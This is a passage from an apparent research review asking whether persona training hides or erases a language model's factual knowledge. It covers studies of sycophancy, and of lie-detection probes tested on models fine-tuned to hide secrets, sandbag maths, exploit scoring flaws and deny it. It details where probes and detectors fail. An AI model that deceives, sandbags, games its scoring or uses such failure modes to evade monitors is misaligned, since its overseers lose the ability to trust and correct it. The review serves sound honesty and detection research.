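Gemma-2-2B is the clearest case, but not all the models behaved like it. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim in the test, and zeroing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its factual accuracy was 50% before and after, which is what guessing would score on equal numbers of true and false statements, so this result is little evidence of whether knowledge survived. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads could perform the same function. But removing the whole sycophancy direction from the activations raised agreement in larger models, by 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B.

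Pandey also studied training that changed how often models agreed with errors. The last column shows either how many of the top 72 heads the two tasks shared or how well a probe trained on users' errors detected false statements.

| Training | Agreement with errors | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads: 57 → 51 |
| DPO against sycophancy, Mistral 7B | 28% → 2% | AUROC: 0.844 → 0.836 |
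| DPO against sycophancy, Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 28% | AUROC: 0.674 → 0.648 |

The figures for Gemma come from different questions than the ablation test. In all three cases, behaviour changed far more than the internal measure. Warmth training changes behaviour in the opposite direction, so a better parallel is Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO. Zephyr was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, yet its heads' rankings for the two tasks matched each other about as closely as Mistral's did. Training can therefore make a model much more agreeable without reorganising the heads that respond to errors, though none of this training gave a model a new character.

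### When the right answer never forms

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each preceded by a user's stated belief in a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average.

To follow the choice through the layers, they used the logit lens, which treats each layer's activation as if it were the final one and reads off a score for every option. They rescaled the scores:

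preference for x = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The least favoured option gets 0 and the most favoured gets 1. In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's was clearly ahead. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to prefer the right answer around layers 16–19. When the prompt included an opinion, the model moved towards the user's answer in those layers and never strongly preferred the right answer.

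Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but what they measured looks more like a failure to retrieve it. If a persona also prevents retrieval, a probe could miss a fact still stored in the weights.

They also patched activations between runs with and without the opinion. In Llama, patching from runs without the opinion into runs with it reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch induced it. However, they patched layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is almost complete. The result confirms that the activations there determine the answer, but it doesn't show where the opinion took effect.

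Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located it more precisely. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly alone and wrongly after a user's opinion. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options without adding an opinion, so that the model's letter changed while its answer stayed right. They then patched activations from the original run into each altered run, at the last token, and calculated:

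recovery = (gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the original run − gap before patching)

The gap is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery in the control jumped at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the run with the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token before retrieval started and then biased what the model retrieved.

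A small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Probes could decode the user's answer from these heads but could not decode the right answer well. Ablating a few of them in Llama removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Ablation adds no information about the right answer, so that answer must have come from the model's own weights. The method is therefore promising for persona models, where nobody knows in advance whether the facts remain.

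Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a separate mechanism was at work, in which other heads suppressed the right answer the model had already given. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged their historical characters in almost the same words. Some of those models may have retracted claims through a similar mechanism, which would make a retraction weaker evidence about what they represent as true.

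Different prompts may partly explain the contrast with Pandey's account. "Am I correct?" requires the model to judge a claim, while a multiple-choice question requires it to find an answer. A model could notice that a claim is wrong without retrieving the right answer. Model size may also matter. Using the logit lens, Pandey saw signs of a late override in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters but none in Llama 3.1 70B.

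Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy and truth share a mechanism. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and known truth directions, and concluded that accuracy and resistance to users are related but distinct. Pandey replies that different prompt formats may have hidden the overlap, and that the same heads can write in different directions for different tasks. For example, agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same heads, but their output was almost at right angles to the direction for factual errors.

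### Misplaced trust in the user's claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that the model is concealing anything. In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the prompt, which is often right. On their account, a sycophantic model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, on questions the models had already answered correctly. The same wrong answer swayed the models more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. A source's influence also grew with its stated record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the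 source.

A model that was hiding its knowledge to please the user should do so less when the user can't see its answer. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who the audience was. This is good evidence against calculated flattery, but training may still have made agreement a habit.

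Unsupported claims also influenced models more when they came from the user than from a neutral third party. Results on expertise conflict too. In the seven small models that Wang and colleagues tested, a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed sycophancy by at most 4.4 points. The conflict may arise because larger models are better at judging reliability, or because models give less weight to what users say about themselves than to descriptions of outside sources.

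If sycophancy means updating too much, reducing it could make a model stubborn. In a test where half the suggested answers were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from reliable sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from reliable sources, so it resisted useful corrections as well as errors.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is high when the model finds an answer unlikely:

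estimated change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

One intervention zeroed the 1,000 weights whose removal was expected to reduce sycophantic answers the most, about one in ten million of the eligible weights, while protecting weights that mattered for ordinary tasks. Sycophancy fell and general performance stayed close to normal, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

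When the team chose weights using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched those in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy reproduced 70–85% of the original weights. Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources therefore share part of a mechanism.

### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about a model that agrees with a user's error, and about what warmth training might have changed.

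| Account | During the wrong answer | If it explains warm models |
|---|---|---|
| The model registers the error but agrees | The activations still mark the claim as wrong | The error signal survives but affects the answer less |
| The right answer never forms | No layer strongly prefers the right answer | The user's opinion biases retrieval more strongly |
| The model trusts the claim too much | The claim's effect grows with its apparent reliability, whoever reads the answer | The model also accepts more correct suggestions, perhaps including those from other sources |

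The last prediction is the easiest to check because it needs only questions and answers. Researchers could ask warm models and their originals questions that both get wrong, have a user suggest the right answer, and compare how often each accepts it. A model that accepts the user's errors but not their corrections would be evidence against the updating account.

More than one of these accounts could be true of the same model. In all of them, the fact remains in the weights, and even a model that comes to trust the user's claim may do so only for that conversation. But none of them explains why a persona model gets plain questions wrong, since those contain no claim to accept.

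### Errors caused by a user's history

Background information about a user can cause errors even when the user states no view on the question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, gave three models factual questions along with summaries or excerpts of a user's past chats. The questions were on topics similar to the chats, but the chats didn't contain the answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.2% correctly when its prompt included a profile of the user and a past session.

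Some of this loss may come from the instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history". A response that followed this instruction by stating that the history contained no answer would count as wrong.

The researchers compared final-layer activations for answers given with and without the history. The activations were less similar when the history had led to a wrong answer than when the answer was still right. The researchers interpret this as a distortion of the model's factual representations. But they averaged the activations over the words of each answer, so the activations would differ even without any distortion, because a wrong answer contains different words from a right one.

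Their measurements of the right answer's probability at each layer are more informative. On questions where the history caused an error, it lowered that probability from the middle layers onwards, most strongly in the upper layers.

To repair the errors, they trained a probe to flag risky questions and then removed the shift that the history had caused. Write h(question, history) for the activation with the history and h(question) for the one without it. The repair is

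h(question, history) − [h(question, history) − h(question)] = h(question)

This raised Llama's score from 17.2% to 80.8%, but the equation shows that it works by restoring the activation from the run without the history. That activation may already contain the answer, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The repair therefore shows that the history caused the errors and that the weights could still produce the right answers, but not that the personalized activations still contained those answers.

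Steering with one fixed direction is a better test of that, because the direction can't supply the answers. Steering raised the same score only to 20.8%. Across twelve combinations of model and personalization method, it added at most 5.6 points in eleven and 22.4 in the other. The right answers may have been largely absent from those activations, or the direction may have been poor. The team computed the direction by comparing factual questions with questions about the user, so it partly reflects the type of question.

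### Why a good probe can steer badly

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that a direction can detect truth very well and still be weak for steering. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on true and false answers from TruthfulQA.

The simplest truth direction is the one Du and colleagues used, the mean difference Δμ between activations for true and false answers. A good probe also takes account of how much each number varies among answers of the same kind. The researchers compared a range of directions:

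w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ measures the variation within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction gives little weight to numbers that vary widely for other reasons. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference.

An example with two numbers in the activations shows why this matters. The figures are invented, and the numbers vary independently.

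| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between true and false answers | 1 | 2 |
| Typical variation among answers of the same kind | 0.5 | 10 |

The second number differs more between true and false answers on average, but it varies so much, perhaps with the topic, that it is almost useless for judging a single answer. If both numbers follow a bell curve, a probe that uses only the first number has an AUROC of about 0.92, while a probe that uses the mean difference gives more weight to the second number and reaches only 0.57.

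Suppose later layers respond to the first number plus twice the second. A push of length 1 along the first number changes their response by 1. A push of the same length along the mean difference changes it by about 2.2, because most of the push goes into the second number. The direction along the first number is therefore less than half as effective at steering, even though it is the better probe.

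In the real models, the best truth probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.97. Steering with these probes shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the mean difference, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Used as a probe, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60–0.89 across truthfulness and sentiment, the other concept compared.

The size of the disadvantage depends on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text format for probing and steering, Gemma's best truth probe steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference, although an intermediate direction did better than either. They measured changes in the models' preference between answers, and such changes don't always alter the answer a model gives.

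If steering a persona model along its truth probe's direction doesn't recover an answer, the model may still hold the fact. Researchers should also try the mean difference before concluding that the fact is gone. They should count right answers, because steering can remove a wrong answer without recovering the fact. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know", abstentions rose by 18–44 percentage points among uncertain errors. Among other errors, on questions the model had answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts, only 3–11% became correct, about as many as with a random direction.

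### What remains to be run on persona models

None of these experiments used a persona-trained model. The sycophancy studies mainly changed the prompt, and the personalization study added a user's history to it. Sadeghi and Becker used existing models with no special character. Pandey's DPO training and the pruning by Shapira and colleagues changed weights, but only to reduce sycophancy.

Two papers describe patching fine-tuned models, which means replacing some of their internal activations, but both measured behaviour instead of factual knowledge. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied a small Qwen model fine-tuned, with a persona in its prompt, to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Replacing its middle-layer activations with those of the untrained model reduced this behaviour, while replacing early or late ones did not. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes an experiment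 that replaced only what misaligned models had computed before the user's question. This restored aligned behaviour, and the same patch made a model trained to be terse write long answers again.

The second kind of patch would be a good way to test whether facts were lost. A token's activations in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations from before a question can't contain its answer. Researchers could replace a warm or historical model's system-prompt activations with the original model's. If the model then answered correctly, its own weights must have supplied the answer, and the fact was suppressed. If it didn't, the persona might be acting on later tokens.

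Ablating opinion heads in a warm model and its original would test only whether the user's opinion blocks facts the warm model still has. If the warm model's extra errors with mistaken users disappeared, those facts had still been available. For errors on questions where the user states no opinion, the ablation would have to target whatever carries the warm tone, and nobody appears to have tested whether that restores the right answers.

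## Lie detectors and other ways to read knowledge a model denies

A model lies when it states something it represents as false. Lying is one form of suppression, so a reliable lie detector could help determine whether the facts a persona model no longer states were erased or only suppressed. Existing detectors use a model's activations, output probabilities or written reasoning. Most of the work on them concerns hidden goals and deliberate deception, but their failures matter just as much for personas.

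### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". It subtracts the average "yes" activation from every "yes" statement and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect those words. It then fits a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, by minimising

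[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the right-hand term is small when one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. In a second test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions to mislead the models. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. Most of the other models resisted the misleading prompts, so testing them couldn't show whether the probe still worked when the answers were wrong.

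The formula rewards any property that reverses when a statement is negated, not only truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that the most prominent property left after removing "yes" and "no" may not be knowledge. A character's opinions would also reverse, since a Darwin persona that says the aether exists will deny that it doesn't exist.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated the two possibilities. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's version accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice, tested them on hard questions with Bob, and calculated

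share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on right answers with Alice, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between the average floor of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.87, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Probes worked most reliably in the middle layers. Contrast-consistent search recovered only 15% when it learned from Alice's and Bob's questions together, so it often found something other than the truth.

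Fine-tuning can therefore make a model consistently wrong in one context while its middle layers still contain the right answers. But these models, like the ones Takashiro and colleagues trained to reply "forgot", were trained in a way that required them to keep the facts. Ordinary persona training doesn't require that.

### Whether a model trained to lie knows better

Testing a lie detector requires a model that is known to be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the model held the belief it was supposed to hide. In some cases, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved deceptively. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the better-supported families, which was trained to tailor replies to a user's gender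 while denying knowledge of it. Yet on new tasks, the version trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues then built 13 models of seven types from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Four types had hidden habits, such as inventing citations about AI safety. Of the other three, one treated every user as female, one treated every user as male, and one deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. For each type, they wrote a system prompt that described the secret and how to deny it. They collected the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the corrected answers without the prompt.

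These models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers kept only the test answers whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The training data also contained such reasoning, so the models might have been copying it. To check, the researchers gave the gender and maths models new tasks that drew on the belief without asking about it. For example, a model that believes the user is female should use the feminine "contente" when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. The Qwen 3.5 gender models acted on the trained gender in 60% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.6 gender models did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

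Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. The problem is worse for persona models. The original model's answers show what it knew before persona training, but whether the persona model still knows it is the question being studied, so nobody can label the persona model's errors as lies in advance.

The table gives median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing scores 0.5.

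| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the instruction probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. So part of the problem was the cut-offs, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, even if most lies score higher than most honest answers. On a persona model, a fixed cut-off could miss suppressed facts that ranking the answers by score would reveal.

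Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole fall in the detectors' scores either. When the researchers gave the original models the gender secret through a system prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, but the other two detectors already scored close to chance. Therefore, only the Did-You-Lie probe's fall points clearly to fine-tuning.

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. It read each model's reasoning and answer and judged whether the model was lying. But the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief, which left the lies that were easiest to catch by reading the reasoning. This detector loses its main advantage if a persona model doesn't write out its reasoning.

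### Stronger probes on the same models

Four months later, a second team (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) got much better results on the same seven types of model in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on up to about 153,000 conversations that ended in a true or false statement. Their most complex probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to each test conversation and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

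They tested the Qwen 3.6 27B version of each type, plus a model of their own. The probe had to distinguish denials of a secret the model had from denials of one it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the gender models, and 0.63 for the maths model. The two teams sampled their answers separately, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the earlier failures clearly didn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

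A much simpler measure than the probe produced a similar improvement. Measuring how much more likely the model was to answer "No" than "Yes" when asked whether it had been truthful gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. These secrets were therefore detectable in the output probabilities, like the shallow suppression that Villuri and colleagues described. This measure is worth trying on a persona model before training a probe.

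The weak result for the maths model may be correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model doesn't necessarily represent itself as underperforming when asked. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

In their own model, the probe's results depended heavily on the active character. When the system prompt marks the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards renting from an invented company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. When the prompt marks the user as a free customer, it behaves like the original model. With the business prompt, the probe separated false denials from true ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). With the free-customer prompt, AUROC fell to 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, although the weights were the same. The researchers suggest that the free-customer character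 may, in effect, not believe it has the goal. A probe might likewise find no sign of lying when a Darwin persona talks about the aether, even if the same model would explain modern physics correctly in another role.

The team also tested six ordinary models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. For all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers truthful or deceptive by reading them, so the two groups differed in wording as well as honesty, and the probes may have relied on the wording.

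### What a probe can track instead of truth

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the most relevant test for personas. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They used only questions the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, so the models still had the right answer to every question.

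The researchers compared true answers given as an assistant with false answers given in character. A probe could separate these just by detecting the character's prompt. They therefore ran a second comparison that placed both answers after the same character prompt. These are some of the AUROC results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Wrong answer follows instructions |
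|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score below 0.5 means the "did you lie?" probe usually rated the false answer as more truthful than the right one. The new probe separated the same answers almost perfectly, so the activations still contained the difference between true and false. This is strong evidence of suppression in prompted characters. If the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.33 on a fine-tuned character, it would look as if the model had adopted the character's beliefs, even if it had only suppressed what it knew.

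The last column shows one reason the older probes failed. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, but the right answer was written "(13)" and only the wrong one, "[11]", followed the instruction. Nearly every older probe scored the wrong answer higher. Another test used false answers that were more probable than true ones, and a third used false beliefs that a character held privately. Each older probe failed at least one of the three tests.

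To build the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore unsurprising, but its success with the characters is more impressive because its training data contained no characters. The new probe may still fail in other cases. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.17 on the characters, so something those tests didn't cover must have caused its errors.

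Other studies identify more factors that may confuse probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports many false alarms when models were sarcastic, played a "wrong answers only" game, or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and lists negation, text probability, deceptive scenarios and style among the things probes have tracked by mistake. Probes also perform worse when their training text doesn't come from the model being tested.

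Persona training could make each of these problems worse:

| What the probe tracks | Why it can pass for truth | How a persona could mislead the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The training statements are mostly affirmative | A contrarian character often says "not" and "never" |
| Probability | True statements are usually more probable | Training makes the character's false claims probable |
| Obedience | Honest answers usually follow instructions | False answers fit the character's role |
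| Deceptive scenarios | The lies in the training data come from stories about deceit | A villain's true statements seem part of such a story |
| Style | Honest and dishonest examples differ in tone | Warm or antiquated wording resembles one group |
| Source of the text | The model didn't write the training examples | The persona's own answers produce unfamiliar activations |

### Persona directions and the words of a denial

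Averaging over many characters is one way to avoid these confusions, because the quirks of any single dataset then matter less. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three dimensions along which the characters and the default assistant differed most. Their probes then used an activation's position on those three dimensions instead of its thousands of values.

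The researchers tested these probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. For the sycophancy datasets, the probes used dimensions from sycophantic and critical characters. When trained on one dataset, these probes usually worked better than ordinary probes on the other datasets, but sometimes worse on the one they were trained on. The researchers also found a deception direction without any labelled lies by subtracting the average of the honest characters from the average of the deceptive ones.

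Al Zami and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The three-dimension probe transferred worse than an ordinary probe, with an average AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.73. The deception direction reached 0.83, and 0.92 after they added ten roles about knowing or not knowing an answer. But on Qwen2.5 72B, the extended direction scored 0.45, below the ordinary probe's 0.56.

One of their datasets comes close to the question of suppressed facts, because in it models deny knowing answers to hazardous questions that they have been shown to know. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so just checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. A direction built only from the new roles caught 88% of the lies, but it was responding to the wording, since it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

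To remove this clue, the researchers compared lies and honest denials that used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They also built a knowledge direction from two sets of questions written by Claude Opus, 60 that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same scripted denials. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

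The next table shows AUROC on identically worded denials at each model's middle layer. The random limit is the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Random limit | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

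The knowledge direction clearly beat the random limit on Llama and Mistral and barely beat it on Qwen. It fell short on Gemma, where the comparison included only 34 lies and the replies shared only their opening sentence. Even the good results don't prove that the direction detects knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions and may have differed in topic.

Al Zami and colleagues also tested versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned to hide the user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on Llama, slightly above a random limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 on Mistral. As a control, they ran the fine-tuned Llama's conversations through the original model, where the direction scored 0.629, so the text alone couldn't explain the Llama result.

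This control would be harder to interpret for a persona's factual errors. The original Llama had no hidden knowledge of the user's gender, but it does have knowledge of continental drift, which a Darwin model might deny. If a probe flagged that denial in both models, it might be detecting the original model's knowledge or just the Victorian prose.

### Asking another character in the same model

Researchers can try to elicit the denied knowledge in the model's own replies, without training a separate probe. Cywiński and colleagues had the most success when they wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. For a Darwin persona, the opening might be "Modern geologists have established that". If the model completes such sentences correctly on many topics, the facts are still in its weights.

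*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, honest character to a model through a LoRA adapter that can be switched on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and add an instruction to review the answer, and the honest character writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to deny doing so. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to answers that mention countries' populations. Because the flaws were invented, an outside reader can't reliably recognise when the model is exploiting them.

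| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The honest character | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The baseline on the same measure as the 96% result is 50%, not the near-0% figure in the abstract, but the improvement is still large. In its reviews, the honest character often named the invented flaws, even though its own training data contained none of them. The model must have learned about them in earlier training, so naming them is much better evidence of retained knowledge than a pass or fail alone.

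The adapter may rely on more than what the main model computed. Average accuracy fell to 85–87% when the researchers kept the adapter off until the review began, which left the activations for the original answer unchanged. They also trained each version only once.

On two smaller models, honest characters generalized well to most kinds of misbehaviour they hadn't been trained to report, but did very badly at spotting invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. Many of a persona's factual errors could be like this, and an honest character might then miss them even if the model could retrieve the right answer when asked directly.

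A better use of the method would be to train the adapter on unrelated topics, switch it on in a persona model, and ask the honest character for the facts that the persona gets wrong. Correct answers would rule out erasure, provided that the adapter's training data didn't contain those facts.

### When the describer supplies the answer

Some newer methods use one language model, the describer, to put another model's activations into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the describer as it processes a prompt. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer to answer questions about a set of inserted activations.

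On a standard test, the describer had to supply facts such as a country's currency from the target model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT scored 0.64 on average and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model also scored 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. The test therefore couldn't show whether the answers came from the target's activations or the describer's own knowledge.

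To separate the two, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, whose countries, favourite foods and games were also invented. The targets learned these details, but LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then trained the describer instead, on invented people that the target knew nothing about. LIT now gave the right detail 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing accounts for some of this, but none of the right answers could have come from the target's knowledge.

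A copy of the original model, though the obvious describer for a persona model, is the worst choice for this purpose because it already knows that the continents drift. It could give the right answer even if persona training had erased the fact from the model under study. A sound test would need facts that the describer doesn't know. Researchers could teach a model invented facts, give it a persona, and use a describer that had never seen those facts. The zero scores suggest that Patchscopes and LIT would recover little.

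Hollinsworth and colleagues used a related tool, activation oracles, as part of their evidence that the maths model may not represent itself as underperforming. Li and colleagues didn't test activation oracles, which would need the same control.

### Using a detector on a persona model

If a lie detector does not flag a Darwin model's claim that the continents have never moved, the model may have forgotten that they move. It is also possible that the model can access this fact only when it is out of character, or that the detector's cut-off no longer suits the fine-tuned model. The result is therefore weak evidence of forgetting without a comparison model that is known to have kept the facts.

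The Alice and Bob models suggest how to build one. Researchers could train a second Darwin model that gives the same false answers when the prompt contains a certain tag and correct modern answers when it doesn't. If the detector worked on this tagged Darwin but not on the ordinary one, forgetting or changed belief would become more likely. If it failed on both, its failure on the ordinary Darwin would be very weak evidence for either.

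A positive result could come from the character's style, so it needs a check. The researchers could have the model state, in character, things that both Darwin and modern science accept, such as that species evolve by natural selection. A detector that flagged these as lies would be responding to the character's voice. The researchers could also test wrong answers to questions the original model could never answer. The model has no suppressed fact to contradict there, so a detector that flagged these as often as wrong answers to questions it could answer wouldn't be detecting suppressed knowledge.

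## What each answer would mean for making models honest

A lie detector can show that an answer conflicts with what a model represents as true, but the remedy depends on why the answer is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduced the honesty test that Shi and colleagues used, found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest about them. Suppression is mostly a failure of honesty, while erasure and belief change are failures of accuracy, so honesty training should fix only suppression.

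If persona training only suppressed the facts, the model doesn't need to relearn them. Changing the persona, steering the activations or a little honesty training should bring back correct answers, even on topics the training never covered. A monitor that reads activations could also detect the suppressed facts.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes two methods that could suit models whose errors depend on what the user says. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same reply with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion. On MMLU, it raised the share of non-sycophantic answers from about 73% to about 90% without lowering accuracy. Weight steering trains one adapter for a behaviour and another for its opposite, then changes the model's weights using the difference between them. It raised accuracy under misleading cues from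 66% to 76%. The warm and cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained would be a natural pair for weight steering.

If the facts are gone, the same methods can at best make the model answer that it doesn't know. Getting the right answers then requires retraining on the facts or looking them up. Kaplan and colleagues found that retraining can damage neighbouring facts, and looking things up helps only if the model reports what it finds. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed information it had just received, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Multiple-choice questions suggested that the model could still identify what the information implied but had become less likely to report it, so a search tool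 would do little to correct such a model's answers.

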